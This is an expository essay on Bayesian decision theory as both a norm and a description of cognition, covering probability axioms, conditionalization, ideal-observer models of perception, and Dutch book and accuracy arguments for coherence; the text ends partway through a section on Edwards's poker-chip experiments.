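# Bayesian models of cognition: a standard for reasoning or a description of it?

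## What does Bayesian decision theory say, and how can it apply to a mind?

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how to form beliefs and choose actions under uncertainty. A credence, or subjective probability, measures how strongly an agent believes a hypothesis, and a utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The theory consists of rules for keeping credences consistent with one another, updating them when evidence arrives, and combining them with utilities to make decisions. Statisticians, economists, philosophers and engineers all use the theory, which is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister.

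Bayesian decision theory began as a normative theory, an account of how a rational agent ought to reason. In recent decades cognitive scientists have used the same mathematics to make descriptive claims about how people and some other animals actually see, move, learn and infer. A descriptive claim may be about a whole person or only some part of a person's mind. Normative and descriptive claims are easy to confuse because their equations look the same.

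### Credences and their rules

A credence is a believer's degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. Suppose a bent coin has a 30% chance of landing heads, but Mary has not noticed the bend and thinks the coin is fair. Her credence in heads is 0.5. She is wrong about the coin, but her credence does not violate any rule of the theory.

The rules for credences at a single moment are the axioms of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933. They start from a set of possible outcomes, and a hypothesis is true for some of them. For a die, the outcomes are the numbers 1 to 6, and the hypothesis "the roll is even" is true for 2, 4 and 6.

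1. Every probability is a number between 0 and 1.
2. The set of all possible outcomes has probability 1.
3. If two hypotheses cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

According to the philosopher Michael Rescorla's *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), chances do satisfy the axioms, while credences should. A voter violates them if she has credence 0.6 that one candidate will win and 0.5 that the only other candidate will. By the third axiom, her credence that either wins must be 1.1, which the first axiom forbids. Credences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent. The best-known argument for coherence is that incoherent credences leave a person open to bets that together lose money whatever happens.

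To say how credences should change, the theory needs conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the supposition of another. In simple cases it is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The probability that a fair die shows 6, on the supposition that the roll is even, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. The rule of conditionalization then tells an agent who learns E, and nothing else, to adopt the old conditional credence as the new credence:

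P_new(H) = P_old(H | E)

Bayes' theorem is a way to calculate the right-hand side. By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) equals both P(H | E) × P(E) and P(E | H) × P(H). If we set these equal and divide by P(E), we get:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the credence in the hypothesis after the evidence. A hypothesis gains credence to the extent that it made the evidence probable and the evidence was otherwise surprising.

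Scientists often use "Bayes' rule" for both the theorem and conditionalization, but Rescorla insists on distinguishing them. The theorem follows from the axioms and the ratio definition, and it relates credences that an agent holds at one time. An agent could satisfy it on both Monday and Tuesday and still have changed her credences overnight without supporting evidence. Conditionalization is a further norm that rules out such changes, and it does not follow from the axioms alone.

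### A worked example

John takes a blood test for a disease that affects 2.5% of the population. The test comes back positive for 5% of healthy people and negative for 5% of people with the disease. John's result is positive. How confident should he be that he is ill?

John knows nothing else relevant, so he sets his prior at the population rate, 0.025. The likelihood of a positive result if he is ill is 0.95. The remaining quantity, P(E), is the overall probability of a positive result, and he finds it by adding the two ways in which one can come about:

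P(positive) = (0.95 × 0.025) + (0.05 × 0.975) = 0.02375 + 0.04875 = 0.0725

The posterior is 0.02375 / 0.0725, or about 0.33. John is still probably healthy.

In a group of 4,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 95 of those 100 test positive. The other 3,900 are healthy, but 195 of them also test positive. So only 95 of the 290 people who test positive are ill. Most positive results come from healthy people, even though the test is rarely wrong about them, because healthy people greatly outnumber the sick. Someone who ignores this difference in numbers and concludes that John is probably ill commits the base-rate fallacy.

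Working in odds also helps. John's prior odds of illness are 1 to 39. A positive result is 19 times as probable if he is ill as if he is healthy (0.95 against 0.05), so his posterior odds are 19 to 39. If a second test's errors were independent of the first's, another positive result would multiply the odds by 19 again and raise his credence that he is ill to about 0.90.

The result depends on the prior as much as on the test. If John had symptoms that put his prior at 0.2, the same positive result would raise it to about 0.83. The axioms do not determine which prior he should start from, which is a problem both for the norm and for its use in psychology.

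None of this tells John what to do. For that the theory adds expected utility, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

On this theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. (Philosophers disagree about the exact definition of expected utility, but the differences don't matter here.) Scientists often use a loss function instead, which states how bad each possible error is, and the agent then minimizes expected loss. Suppose that John would lose 10 units if the disease were left untreated, and that a treatment which always works has a loss of 2 units whether or not he needs it. After the positive test, doing nothing has an expected loss of about 3.3 and treatment a loss of 2, so he should take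 the treatment even though he is probably healthy. Before the test, doing nothing had an expected loss of only 0.25, so treatment would have been a mistake. What John should believe and what he should do are separate questions, so an observer who saw only that he took the medicine could not conclude that he thought he was ill.

### Three uses of one theory

People use Bayesian decision theory in three ways. They use it to evaluate decisions and inferences by working out how an idealized rational agent would proceed, as game theorists do for players in strategic situations. They also use it to guide their own reasoning. Alan Turing and I. J. Good applied Bayesian methods to the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War, and analysts used them to find the wreckage of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Finally, they use it to describe how a person, a part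 of a mind, a robot or some other system makes inferences.

Bayesian decision theory can serve as a standard, a guide or a description, and these uses are easy to confuse. It is a good guide partly because it is a good standard. A search team, for example, wants to know where a rational searcher would look. Psychologists often defend a Bayesian description of people by arguing that people are roughly rational, which uses the standard to support the description. In robotics, one model can serve all three purposes. An engineer works out how an ideal agent would find its way through an unfamiliar building, programs a robot accordingly, and then uses the same model to describe what the robot does.

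Still, the difference between a standard and a description matters when behaviour and theory disagree. Suppose John sees his positive result and says he is 95% certain to be ill. If the theory is a standard, John has made a mistake, but if it is a description of how John thinks, the theory is wrong and a psychologist should look for a better one. If his answer had matched the calculation instead, it would meet the standard, but it wouldn't show how he reached it.

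### From a person to a visual system

People don't see that a ball is round by doing a sum, as John can on paper. When cognitive scientists apply Bayesian decision theory to vision, they usually apply it to a subpersonal system, a part of the mind whose workings the person neither controls nor observes. The nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz had an early version of this idea. He proposed that perception depends on unconscious inference.

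Many different scenes could produce the same pattern of light on the retina, and the nervous system adds noise of its own, yet people mostly see their surroundings accurately. Rescorla sets out a Bayesian account in which vision does this by inference. The hypothesis is some state of the world, such as an object's shape, distance or speed, and the evidence is the sensory signal. The prior reflects which states of the world are common, and the likelihood reflects how those states produce signals, including the laws of optics and the noise.

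A grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. People see a bump. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the visual system has equal priors for bumps and dents, and a prior of 0.9 that light comes from above. Both scenes would produce the image equally well, so the posterior for a bump is 0.9, and the preference for a bump comes entirely from the prior about the light.

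Most perceptual quantities vary continuously, so the models replace a list of probabilities with a curve called a probability density. The area under the curve over any range of values is the probability of that range. Bayes' theorem has the same form as before, with the height of the posterior curve at each value proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The more precise the signal, the narrower the likelihood and the further the posterior moves from the prior towards the signal.

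A posterior spreads credence over many possibilities, but we see an object at one distance. Given a posterior, the loss function determines which single estimate is best. For example, a posterior might give an object a 40% probability of being 2 metres away, 30% of being 5 metres away and 30% of being 6 metres away. If every error is equally bad, however large, the best estimate is the most probable value, 2 metres. If the loss from an error grows in proportion to its size, the best estimate is the median, 5 metres. If it grows with the square of the error, the best estimate is the mean, 4.1 metres, even though the posterior gives the object no chance of being there. The same beliefs can support three different percepts, so a modeller who wants to predict what someone will see has to specify the loss function as well as the prior and the likelihood.

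Some models do not minimize expected loss. In what psychologists call probability matching, the system chooses each answer with a probability equal to its posterior probability. If a bump has a posterior probability of 0.9, the system would report a bump 90% of the time and a dent 10% of the time, and it would be right 82% of the time. A system that always reported a bump would be right 90% of the time.

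There is little point in advising or reproaching a visual system, so when the theory is applied to a visual system instead of a person, description becomes the most important of the three uses. The person need not recognize or endorse the credences in the model, and the losses need not correspond to anything the person wants. A person's explicit probability judgements might also break the rules while their visual system follows them, or the reverse.

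### The ideal observer

Perception researchers have used the theory without needing any such claim about the inside of the head. They use it to define an ideal observer, a model that makes the best possible estimate from given signals, a prior and a loss function. Kersten and Mamassian (2009) point out in *Ideal Observer Theory* that costs and benefits determine what counts as "best", so no observer is ideal in general. Likewise, "optimal" throughout this literature means having the lowest expected loss relative to a stated prior, likelihood and loss function.

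Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, illustrate the elements of Bayesian decision theory with an example from signal detection theory, in which an observer must say whether a faint signal is present. There are two states of the world, present and absent. The sensory state is a single number, the apparent strength of the signal, which varies from trial to trial. It follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when the signal is absent and on 1 when it is present. The observer earns one unit for a correct answer and nothing for an error. If the two states are equally common, the best possible rule is to answer "present" whenever the strength exceeds 0.5, the point where the two curves cross.

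An observer who follows that rule is right only about 69% of the time, because the curves overlap and no processing can recover information that the signal does not contain. So even an ideal observer can make many mistakes, and a person who makes many may still be performing as well as anyone could.

The best decision rule depends on the rewards and on how often the signal appears. Maloney and Zhang consider what happens if a correct "present" earns only half a unit. The observer should demand stronger evidence before giving that answer, so the cut-off rises from 0.5 to about 1.2. It rises to exactly the same value if the rewards stay equal but the signal appears on only a third of the trials. An experimenter who measured only the cut-off could not tell whether the observer's expectations or potential rewards had changed. The same problem arises in much more complicated models.

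Geisler, Burge and colleagues (2014) note that perception researchers use Bayesian decision theory in two different ways, one of which is to derive ideal observers. Maloney and Zhang describe the extremes. Some researchers compute ideal performance and compare people with it, without claiming that visual processing is in any sense Bayesian. Others propose that the brain carries out the inference the model describes. Near-ideal performance does not by itself establish this stronger claim. *Bayesian Perception*, a philosophical critique, notes that when performance turns out to be close to optimal, it is natural to presume that the model has also captured the procedure the visual system uses.

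The vision scientist David Marr supplied the usual vocabulary for this distinction. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) argued that understanding a device that processes information requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register. The level of computational theory covers what the machine computes and why. The cash register adds, and addition is the right operation because of what shoppers and shops expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles and paying for each should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Mathematically, only addition meets those conditions. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine adds, such as whether it uses Arabic or binary numerals and whether it adds the last digits first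 and carries. The level of hardware covers the physical parts. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the cash register on very different hardware.

Marr stressed that the levels are only loosely connected. A machine that adds, for example, could use any of many numeral systems and procedures. Most Bayesian models of perception belong at the level of computational theory, where they specify a problem and its best solution but not how that solution is computed. In the signal detection task, one observer could reach the ideal cut-off by working out a posterior on every trial and comparing expected gains. Another could have a fixed threshold at 0.5, perhaps from long practice, and never represent a probability. Both would give the same answer on every trial. Telling them apart would require changing the task, for instance by making the signal rarer without warning or practice,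 and seeing which one adjusts.

Another reason to separate the levels is practical. Outside simple cases, the sum that gives P(E) can be too long for any real system to compute, so a mind that did Bayesian inference would mostly have to approximate it.

### A short history

Bayes died in 1761, and his friend Richard Price had his essay on the doctrine of chances published in 1763. From 1774, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed the approach into a system and applied it to astronomy, population statistics and the law. Neither Bayes nor Laplace clearly distinguished credence from chance. Frank Ramsey in Britain and Bruno de Finetti in Italy did so independently, in work published in 1931 and 1937, and made credence the proper subject of the theory. After the Second World War, psychologists adopted their version as a standard for human judgement. In the 1960s Ward Edwards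 and his colleagues compared how people revised probabilities with what Bayes' theorem required, and concluded that people revised them in the right direction but not far enough.

That fairly favorable verdict did not last. In the early 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to publish experiments in which people systematically departed from the theory, for example by focusing on the evidence in front of them and neglecting base rates like the 2.5% in John's case. They found the results discouraging for anyone who wanted to see people as reasonable intuitive statisticians. Many psychologists concluded that Bayesian decision theory might work as a norm but had failed as a description.

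The revival came from people who asked different questions. In 1987 Roger Shepard studied generalization, such as how a bird that has found one berry good to eat decides which others to try. He treated this as an inference about an unknown range of edible berries. A berry of nearly the same colour as the first falls inside most of the possible ranges that include the first, while a very different one falls inside few. Averaging over these ranges predicts that willingness to generalize drops steeply at first and then levels off as berries become less similar, much as it does in experiments with humans and other animals. The account does not require the animal to report a probability. John Anderson extended the strategy in 1990 under the name of rational analysis. The investigator specifies the goal of a mental capacity, models its environment, makes as few assumptions as possible about computational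 limits, derives the best behaviour, and checks it against the data, revising the analysis if the fit is poor. *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991) explains that the predictions come from the statistical structure of the environment and not from an assumed structure of the mind.

Memory was one of Anderson's main cases. If the purpose of memory is to have ready what a person is likely to need, then things should be easier to recall the more likely they are to be needed. Anderson and Lael Schooler looked for those odds in *New York Times* headlines, treating each appearance of a word as a demand on the reader's memory. Words recurred in roughly the pattern the analysis had assumed, and this pattern matched the broad effects of memory experiments, though there were too few data for precise predictions. The finding partly answered the charge that the analyst had invented an environment to suit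 the results. In *The rational analysis of mind and behavior* (2000), Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford argued that the method also linked formal principles such as probability theory to the everyday rationality of successful thought and action. They also saw it as a way to reinterpret reasoning experiments that had seemed to show human irrationality.

Kahneman and Tversky's findings still stood, but they applied more narrowly than many had supposed. Their participants made explicit judgements, often about probabilities that an experimenter had stated in words. The experiments left open whether a visual system, or a person who is not thinking about probability, follows the rules more closely. They also left open whether some of the errors are to be expected from a mind that approximates a calculation too long to finish.

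## Why should beliefs obey these rules, and what do the rules leave open?

Anyone who describes the judgments Kahneman and Tversky recorded as errors assumes that people ought to follow the rules of probability. Rescorla openly makes that assumption, as most cognitive scientists do, and leaves others to defend it. Their arguments appeal to bets, accuracy or preferences. Each supports a weaker conclusion than the unqualified claim that people whose beliefs break the rules of probability are irrational.

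### Losing money for certain

The Dutch book argument, which goes back to Ramsey and de Finetti, treats credences as betting prices. Suppose Ann has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it won't. A ticket that pays 100 if it rains and nothing otherwise is worth 60 to her, and she should be willing to buy or sell it at that price. The same is true of a ticket that pays 100 if it stays dry. She will therefore pay a bookmaker 120 for the pair. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she gets 100 back and loses 20 whether or not it rains. If her credences had both been 0.4, the bookmaker could have bought both tickets from her for 80 and collected 100.

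The Dutch book theorem generalizes the example. If someone's prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices is certain to lose them money. This is a reason to obey the axioms only if obeying them prevents such a loss. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that it does, at least for finite sets of bets.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects the objections. Ann can refuse to bet, and she may never meet a clever bookmaker. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that if being open to a sure loss counts against Ann's credences, being open to a sure gain seems to count equally in their favour. She is as willing to sell her tickets for 60 as to buy them, and she would make a guaranteed profit of 20 if someone bought both.

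Hájek also offers a repair, which is to note that people accept bets that look favourable to them as well as bets that look exactly fair. A coherent person with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would also sell the same two tickets for 60 each, and would make the same 20. So Ann's incoherence exposes her to sure losses without giving her any sure gains that a coherent person couldn't also make.

Even so, nobody has to bet. The usual reply, which has some support in Ramsey's own text, is that the bets only illustrate a fault in how Ann values things. The two tickets together are as good as 100 in cash, but she values them at 120 when they are offered as tickets and at 100 when offered as cash. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, goes further and tries to avoid any assumption about how Ann would behave. He argues that her credences justify regarding each price as fair, whether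 or not she would ever pay it, and that credences are defective as beliefs if they justify prices that cannot all be fair.

But it is hard to keep preferences out of the argument. A man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus might accept either of two bets costing 2 dollars each and sensibly refuse to take both. Adding up the prices of separate bets works only for someone who values every dollar equally and cares about nothing else. Christensen later restricted the argument to such "simple agents", but a sure loss then reveals a fault in their credences and preferences taken together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, given idealized assumptions about how credences guide valuation, incoherence is a defect in how a person evaluates options. It does not follow that an incoherent person is irrational all things considered. This conclusion seems right, but it is much weaker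 than what the argument is reputed to show.

### Missing the truth for certain

Bets are a roundabout way to find fault with a belief. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proposed a more direct argument, building on a theorem of de Finetti's. A credence aims at the truth, so the ideal credence is 1 in what is true and 0 in what is false. A common measure of how far someone falls short is squared error, also known as the Brier score. If it rains, Ann's score is:

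(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the total is again 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. So Ann can work out, without knowing whether it will rain, that another pair of credences is closer to the truth than her own. Such an alternative exists for every incoherent set of credences and for no coherent one.

A graph shows why, with credence in rain on one axis and credence in dry weather on the other. The truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it stays dry, and the coherent credences are the points on the straight line between them. Ann's credences are at (0.6, 0.6), off the line. The nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to the truth than hers whether or not it rains.

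Distances on this graph depend on squaring the errors, and a critic can ask why anyone should square them. If we just add up the sizes of the errors, Ann's total is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, which is also the total for 0.5 and 0.5, so she is no longer at a disadvantage. With three possibilities, incoherent credences can even have a smaller total error than coherent ones. Someone who gives credence 1/3 to each of three horses has a total error of 4/3 whichever horse wins. Someone who gives all three horses credence 0, which is incoherent, has a total error of only 1.

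The standard reply is that absolute error is a bad measure of accuracy for reasons that do not involve Ann. A coherent person whose credence in rain is 0.6 expects an absolute error of 0.48 if she keeps that credence, but only 0.4 if she becomes certain of rain. She would therefore have a reason to become certain without new evidence. With squared error, she expects 0.24 if she stays at 0.6 and 0.4 if she moves to 1, and every other credence has a higher expected error than 0.6. Statisticians call measures with this feature strictly proper. Joyce's conclusion holds for every continuous, strictly proper measure that adds up the scores of separate credences, so it does not depend on squaring.

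This argument may be circular. It was meant to show that coherent credences are not defective, but strict propriety comes close to assuming this, because it ensures that anyone with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any others. Joyce answers that any coherent set of credences could be the right one for somebody, such as a person who knows that the chances are exactly those numbers, so a measure that always favoured some other credences would be mistaken. This is plausible, but it also assumes that credences should match known chances. Nor does the argument determine which credences Ann should adopt. She knows that 0.5 and 0.5 would be an improvement, but if the forecast is good she might have much better reason to adopt 0.8 and 0.2.

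### Changing one's mind

Neither argument so far restricts how credences change. The best-known defence of conditionalization is a betting argument that the philosopher David Lewis devised. Suppose Ben is coherent. His credence that tomorrow morning will be cloudy is 0.5, and his credence in rain, on the supposition of clouds, is 0.6. But he plans to lower his credence in rain to 0.4 if he does see clouds. This evening a bookmaker sells him three tickets, each at a price he considers fair:

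- for 30, a ticket that pays 100 if the morning is cloudy and it then rains;
- for 30, a ticket that pays 60 if the morning is not cloudy;
- for 10, a ticket that pays 20 if the morning is cloudy.

Ben has spent 70. If the morning is clear, he collects 60 and has lost 10. If it is cloudy, he collects 20, and the bookmaker offers him 40 for the first ticket, which is now simply a bet on rain. Ben's new credence in rain is 0.4, so he thinks the price is fair and sells. He has received 60 in total and has again lost 10. The bookmaker had to know Ben's credences and his plan, but nothing about the weather. John, the patient in the earlier example, would face the same problem if he planned to respond to a positive test with a credence of 0.95 instead of 0.33. With the bets reversed and a stake of 100, he would lose about 4.50.

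The argument holds only under certain conditions. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker has to know Ben's plan in advance. If Ben has no plan and merely finds himself less confident in the morning, no strategy guarantees the bookmaker a profit. J. Dmitri Gallow found that the things Ben might learn must also exclude one another. Suppose Ben will learn either that the morning is cloudy or that it is windy, when it could be both. If he conditionalizes, either piece of news will raise his credence that it is both. A bookmaker who can foresee that rise can exploit it, so in this case Ben loses by following the rule.

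Van Fraassen also used bets over time to defend a principle called Reflection: supposing that you will later have credence *r* in a hypothesis, your credence in it now should be *r*. Christensen's counterexample is a man who has just taken a drug that will make him confident, in an hour, that he can fly. He plainly shouldn't treat that future confidence as evidence, yet a bookmaker can profit from his refusal. A sure loss over time is therefore not always a sign of irrationality. A defender of Lewis can answer that the drugged man is predicting a malfunction, while Ben has chosen his rule. That distinction is fair, but it means that something other than the loss would have to explain why Ben is irrational.

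In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an argument for conditionalizing that doesn't involve bookmakers. They also evaluated plans, and showed that the plan to conditionalize has the highest expected accuracy of all those available, judged by a person's present credences.

### Deriving credences from preferences

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage instead began with preferences between acts and derived both credences and utilities from them. Ramsey had sketched a similar approach in the 1920s.

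In Savage's theory, an act determines the outcome a person gets in each possible state of the world. One of his examples is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl makes a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, but ruins the other five and leaves no omelette if it is rotten. Using the saucer protects the other eggs but means washing the saucer.

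Savage laid down seven axioms for preferences among such acts. One is that preferences rank all the acts without cycles. Another is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states should make no difference to which act is better. A third is that someone who would rather win a small prize if one event happens than if another does should have the same preference when the prize is large. The rest are more technical, and one of them in effect ensures that there are events fine-grained enough to measure other events against.

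Credences can then be inferred from choices. If the cook would rather stake a prize on the egg being good than on its being rotten, she considers it more likely to be good. We can measure her credence by comparing the egg with a fair coin. Four tosses have 16 equally likely results. If she is indifferent between staking the prize on the egg being good and staking it on a set of 15 of those results, her credence that the egg is good is 15/16, or about 0.94. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all the axioms ranks acts as if she were maximizing expected utility, with a single set of coherent credences and a utility scale that is fixed except for its zero and unit.

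The theorem shows only that the cook acts as if she had numbers in her head, so it gives no direct support to a descriptive theory. As a norm, the conclusion is only as compelling as the axioms.

Savage himself doubted how widely the rules could be applied. Taken strictly, the theory would require the cook to list every policy for the rest of her life and every state of the world that might bear on it, and then choose once and for all. Savage thought this ridiculous, and added that even planning a picnic or playing chess in this way is beyond human power. He therefore confined the theory to "small worlds", simplified problems like the cook's. But the value of a five-egg omelette depends on who is coming to lunch and on much else that the small world leaves out, so the omelette is not really a final outcome. Savage could give no general rule for when a small world is good enough, and left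 it to judgement and experience.

Every theory simplifies, and leaving out details is harmless when they would not change the ranking of the acts. But this reply does not help someone who encounters a possibility she had not listed, because conditionalization only redistributes credence among the possibilities already on her list.

### Where should credences start?

Even inside a small world, coherence allows very different credences. Two doctors might agree that a positive result is 19 times as probable in a sick patient as in a healthy one, but start with credences of 0.01 and 0.5 that a certain patient is ill. If both are coherent and conditionalize on one positive result, their credences become about 0.16 and 0.95.

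Subjective Bayesians, including de Finetti and Savage, accept this. Jackson observes in *Settling the Unsettled* that traditional Bayesianism, though otherwise very demanding, permits different people to draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Subjectivists add that shared evidence tends to bring people's beliefs closer together. After three independent positive results, the doctors' credences would be about 0.986 and 0.9999.

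This convergence fails if someone's prior is exactly 0, because no evidence can change it, and an extremely low prior may take longer to overcome than anyone has. People must also agree, at least roughly, about the likelihoods. If a conspiracy theorist thinks that officials are more likely to deny a plot when there is one, each denial will raise his credence in the plot while lowering other people's. Konek points out in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that conspiracy theorists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events) may both be perfectly coherent, and so immune to Dutch books. The superforecasters' credences are still much better guides to action.

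Objective Bayesians such as the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the physicist E. T. Jaynes held that a given body of evidence supports a particular prior, which anyone with that evidence should adopt. The oldest proposal is the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. Its weakness is that there is often more than one way to divide up the possibilities, and different ways can give different credences. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and we know nothing else. If we spread our credence evenly over side length, our credence that a cube's side is under half a metre is 1/2. But a cube with half-metre sides has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic metre, so if we spread our credence evenly over volume, the answer is 1/8.

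To choose prior probabilities, Jeffreys devised a rule that gives the same results whether we describe a quantity as a length or a volume, and Jaynes looked for symmetries in the statement of the problem. These methods give sensible answers in many statistical problems, but they don't always agree, and it is unclear how to apply them to a question like who will win an election.

A middle position requires credences to match known chances and otherwise leaves people free. It explains why John started from the population rate, but it would not settle his prior if he had an unusual combination of symptoms that no one had statistics on. A psychologist who wants to compare people with "the" Bayesian answer has the same problem and must make an assumption about their priors. Whether those priors should match the environment is a further question.

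### Ellsberg's urn

Some critics reject the demand for a single precise credence, whatever its source. Their best-known case comes from the American economist Daniel Ellsberg, who published it in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
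|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people choose A over B, and many of the same people choose D over C. Each choice seems sensible, since A and D are the bets whose chances of winning are known, but no coherent credences fit both. If A has higher expected utility than B, red must be more probable than black. If D has higher expected utility than C, black or yellow must be more probable than red or yellow, so black must be more probable than red. A different utility scale wouldn't remove the contradiction, because all four bets have the same two prizes. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same if the ball is yellow, as do C and D, and the two decisions are identical once we cover the yellow column.

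One response is that the choices are a mistake, and that people should change one of them once they see the conflict. Savage had reacted this way to an earlier puzzle from the French economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility scale makes both preferences maximize expected utility, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of a million removed from each option. Savage shared both preferences at first, but reversed one after thinking it over. But Ellsberg reported that several people who knew the axioms well, including Savage, still wanted to keep their urn choices after reflection.

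Another response is to change the theory. Perhaps someone who knows nothing about the proportion of black balls should not have a precise credence in black. The evidence fixes red at 1/3 but allows anything from 0 to 2/3 for black. We can represent this state of mind as a set of probability functions, and one simple decision rule ranks each bet by its lowest expected payoff across the set. That payoff is about 33 for A, 0 for B, about 33 for C (since there might be no yellow balls), and about 67 for D. The rule therefore selects A and D, which are the bets people choose.

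Imprecise credences have problems of their own. The philosopher Adam Elga described two bets offered one after the other. The first loses 10 if a hypothesis is true and wins 15 if it is false. The second wins 15 if the hypothesis is true and loses 10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain 5. Suppose a person's credence in the hypothesis ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. In the worst case, the first bet has an expected loss of 5 and the second an expected loss of 7.50. If she judges each bet separately by the rule above, she declines both and misses the certain gain. Defenders reply that someone who knows both bets are coming should settle on a plan for the pair. Elga's supporters then ask why she should keep to the plan after she has decided on the first bet and the second looks bad.

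The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists expected utility and precise credences among the disputed parts of the theory. So when people in an experiment violate one of these requirements, it is not always clear that they are reasoning badly.

### Is it any good to be almost coherent?

Human beings cannot be fully coherent, partly because exact computation is too demanding. The axioms, as usually formulated, also require credence 1 in every logical truth, however obscure. Jackson describes two logic students who meet an unfamiliar formula that happens to be a logical truth. One gives it credence 0.5, and the other, with no better grounds, gives it credence 1. Only the second student's credence satisfies the axioms, but most of us would think the first student more reasonable.

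The norm would have little bearing on people like these if coherence had value only when it was perfect. Jackson's essay is a commentary on *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), in which the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that approaching coherence is more like learning a language than competing for a job, because someone who speaks a language imperfectly still gets much of the benefit, while the runner-up for a job gets nothing.

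Ann's case supports this. If she moves halfway to the nearest coherent credences, from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55, her sure loss on the two tickets falls from 20 to 10. Her squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whatever the weather, which is three-quarters of the largest reduction she could be certain of. More generally, De Bona and Staffel (2017) prove in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy.

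The restriction to "certain ways" matters because less incoherent credences aren't always closer to the truth. Credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.15 in dry weather are closer to coherence than Ann's original pair, but if it stays dry, they score about 1.53, far worse than her 0.52.

Konek's example raises a different problem. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is correctly 0.2, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. Moving to the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 in each, would reduce his squared error from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands. But given what he knows about the coin, he should obviously keep his credence in heads at 0.2 and raise his credence in tails to 0.8, which would reduce his squared error to 0.32 on average.

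The nearest coherent credences could also lead Joshua to choose badly. Suppose one option pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, while a riskier one loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the real chances, the riskier option is worth 4.6 on average and the safer one 3.8. Joshua's original credence in heads leads him to the better option. If he raised it to 0.5 to become coherent, he would switch to the worse one. Konek concludes that immunity to sure loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. He proposes measuring their practical value with strictly proper scores instead. He shows that if the practical and epistemic scores are similar enough, some path towards coherence is certain to improve both. Staffel offered a way to evaluate imperfect thinkers and did not claim to tell them which credences to change. Jackson finds this a little disappointing in a theory meant for people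 who fall short of the ideal.

Incoherent credences are also difficult to update on new evidence, because conditionalization is not defined for them. In *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021), De Bona and Staffel extend Lewis's betting argument to identify a property that a good updating plan should have whether or not the starting credences are coherent. Babic objects that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent person less coherent, depending on which evidence turns up. Two people might then swap places in a ranking of coherence through luck, without either reasoning any better or worse.

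## Do people revise probabilities by the amount Bayes' rule requires?

Two doctors can both have coherent probabilities and still disagree about a patient, because coherence does not determine their priors. An experimenter who wants to compare people's judgments with Bayes' rule therefore needs a problem in which nobody can reasonably dispute the prior or the likelihoods. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards and his colleagues designed such problems using poker chips.

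### Twelve poker chips

Suppose one bag of chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is 70% blue and 30% red. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they came from the mostly red bag is 97%. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, cites Edwards's report that most people estimate it at roughly 70% or 80%.

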